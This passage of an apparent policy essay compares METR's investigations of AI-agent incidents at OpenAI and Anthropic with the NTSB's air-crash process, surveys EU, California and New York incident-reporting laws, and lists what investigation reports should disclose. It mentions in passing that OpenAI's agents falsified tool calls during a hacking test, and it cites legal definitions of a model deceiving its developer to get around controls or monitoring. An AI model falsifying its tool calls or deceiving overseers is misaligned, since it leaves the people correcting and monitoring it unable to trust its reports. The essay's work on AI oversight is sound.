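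Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties might well have to withdraw from an audit. METR has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which may allow it to fix the staffing problem, but more money would not give it the right to stay if Anthropic asked it to leave.

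### Investigating like an air-crash board

Some critics of the OpenAI engagement would prefer something like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates air accidents. The NTSB also relies heavily on the companies involved, because the people who built an aircraft understand it best. It names the airline, the manufacturers and often the pilots' union as parties to the investigation, and their specialists help NTSB staff collect the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't take part. The staff then analyse the evidence without the parties, and the board's members vote on the probable cause.

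| | METR at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to investigate | OpenAI's invitation | Federal law, backed by subpoenas |
| Scope | Seven agreed questions, with dates set by OpenAI | The NTSB decides |
| Original records | OpenAI keeps them and supplies copies | The NTSB takes the flight recorders to its own laboratory |
| Company specialists | Prepare data and answer questions | Help collect facts under the NTSB's direction |
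| Power over the text | OpenAI may redact non-public information | Parties may propose findings, but the board decides what to publish |
| Time to a report | 28 days | About 30 days for a preliminary report, and often one to two years for the final one |

Keeping the collection of facts separate from judging them would work well in other investigations too. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how they had assembled the datasets, and any outside investigator would need the same kind of explanation. Those researchers did not need a say in what the final report emphasized.

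The NTSB also restricts what parties announce during an investigation. It removed Tesla from an investigation in 2018 for releasing information about a fatal crash, and in 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company discussed a door-panel failure with journalists. OpenAI, by contrast, presented its own account at the Black Hat security conference before METR had published anything. There is a case for letting companies speak early in AI agent incidents, since other laboratories may need an urgent warning, but the companies could give the facts and leave the explanation to the investigators.

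Air-crash investigators also handle sensitive records. US law forbids the NTSB from releasing cockpit voice recordings but allows it to publish a transcript of the relevant parts. An AI investigator could treat raw chains of thought similarly by paraphrasing the sensitive ones, as METR did. But the NTSB decides which parts are relevant, whereas OpenAI set the limit of thirty raw snippets.

Another legal rule could ease METR's worry about discouraging companies. Nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although investigators' factual reports are admissible. Companies therefore have less to fear from a blunt conclusion. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators write more freely, and if they also had a legal right of access, they would no longer have to worry about being invited back.

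Other parts of the system would need more work. The NTSB has its own laboratory for reading flight recorders. An AI equivalent would need its own computers and investigator models, or it would still have to borrow them from the company under investigation. It would also need the right to run the suspect model's weights, which has no real counterpart in aviation. Two years would be too long to wait for every conclusion, because an AI company may train several new models in that time. Publishing early findings and a fuller report later would suit AI incidents better.

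Researchers at RAND, who reviewed the NTSB's method at the end of the 1990s, warned that parties facing expensive lawsuits have conflicts of interest, and urged the board to use more independent experts. An AI board would face the same problem and would have even fewer experts who have never worked for a large laboratory.

### What the law requires

No such board for AI existed in December 2026, but three laws deal with serious incidents at frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models.

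The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it with fines a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines of five days for an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model and 60 days after the incident is resolved for a final report. The developer has to describe the chain of events and analyse the root cause. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that was never for sale, such as OpenAI's research model.

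California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents that injure people or cause a catastrophe. The part closest to the 2026 incidents covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and has to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met the first condition, because they falsified tool calls in a test designed to measure hacking rather than honesty. Whether they met the second is open to dispute.

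New York's RAISE Act has a similar duty with a deadline of 72 hours, but takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public how it investigated. The European root cause analysis comes closest, but it goes to regulators, and a developer could write one without mentioning which model had read the transcripts or how many were missing. California requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It also exempts these reports from its public records law. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that doesn't determine what those outsiders may publish.

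### What a report should disclose

Until a law settles the matter, laboratories and their investigators decide how much of their method to reveal. A useful report would disclose at least the following:

1. The terms of the investigation. Readers should know who chose the questions and dates, who paid for the work and the computing, and who could cut or change the text. If a conclusion depends on redacted evidence, the investigators should mark it.
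2. The records covered and the records missing. This means the number of transcripts, the dates, how somebody selected them, and the known gaps. METR does this well.
3. The models used and their relation to the suspects. For each model, investigators should give the exact version, the tasks it did, the safeguards in place, and whether it shares weights, a family or a developer with any suspect agent. They should also say which other models they were free to use.
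4. The checks they performed. "We spot-checked the results" tells a reader very little. "The model found 27 of 30 planted cases, and two people read 200 transcripts chosen at random" lets the reader work out what the search could have missed. Investigators should also list the mistakes they caught, as METR did for some of its analysis agents.
5. Their confidence in each finding, with the reason. One level of confidence for a whole report is too coarse when some findings depend on the investigator model much more than others, as METR's do.
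6. Disagreements that remain. If the laboratory disputes a finding, or two investigator models read an important passage differently, both versions belong in the report, with the entry numbers of the original records.
7. Later corrections. Anthropic's July report promised updates if the details changed, and the company later revised both the number of incidents and its explanation of them. A correction should appear on the original report as well as in the new one, with its date and the old wording still visible. It should also identify the method that failed, so that readers can reconsider any other finding that relied on it.
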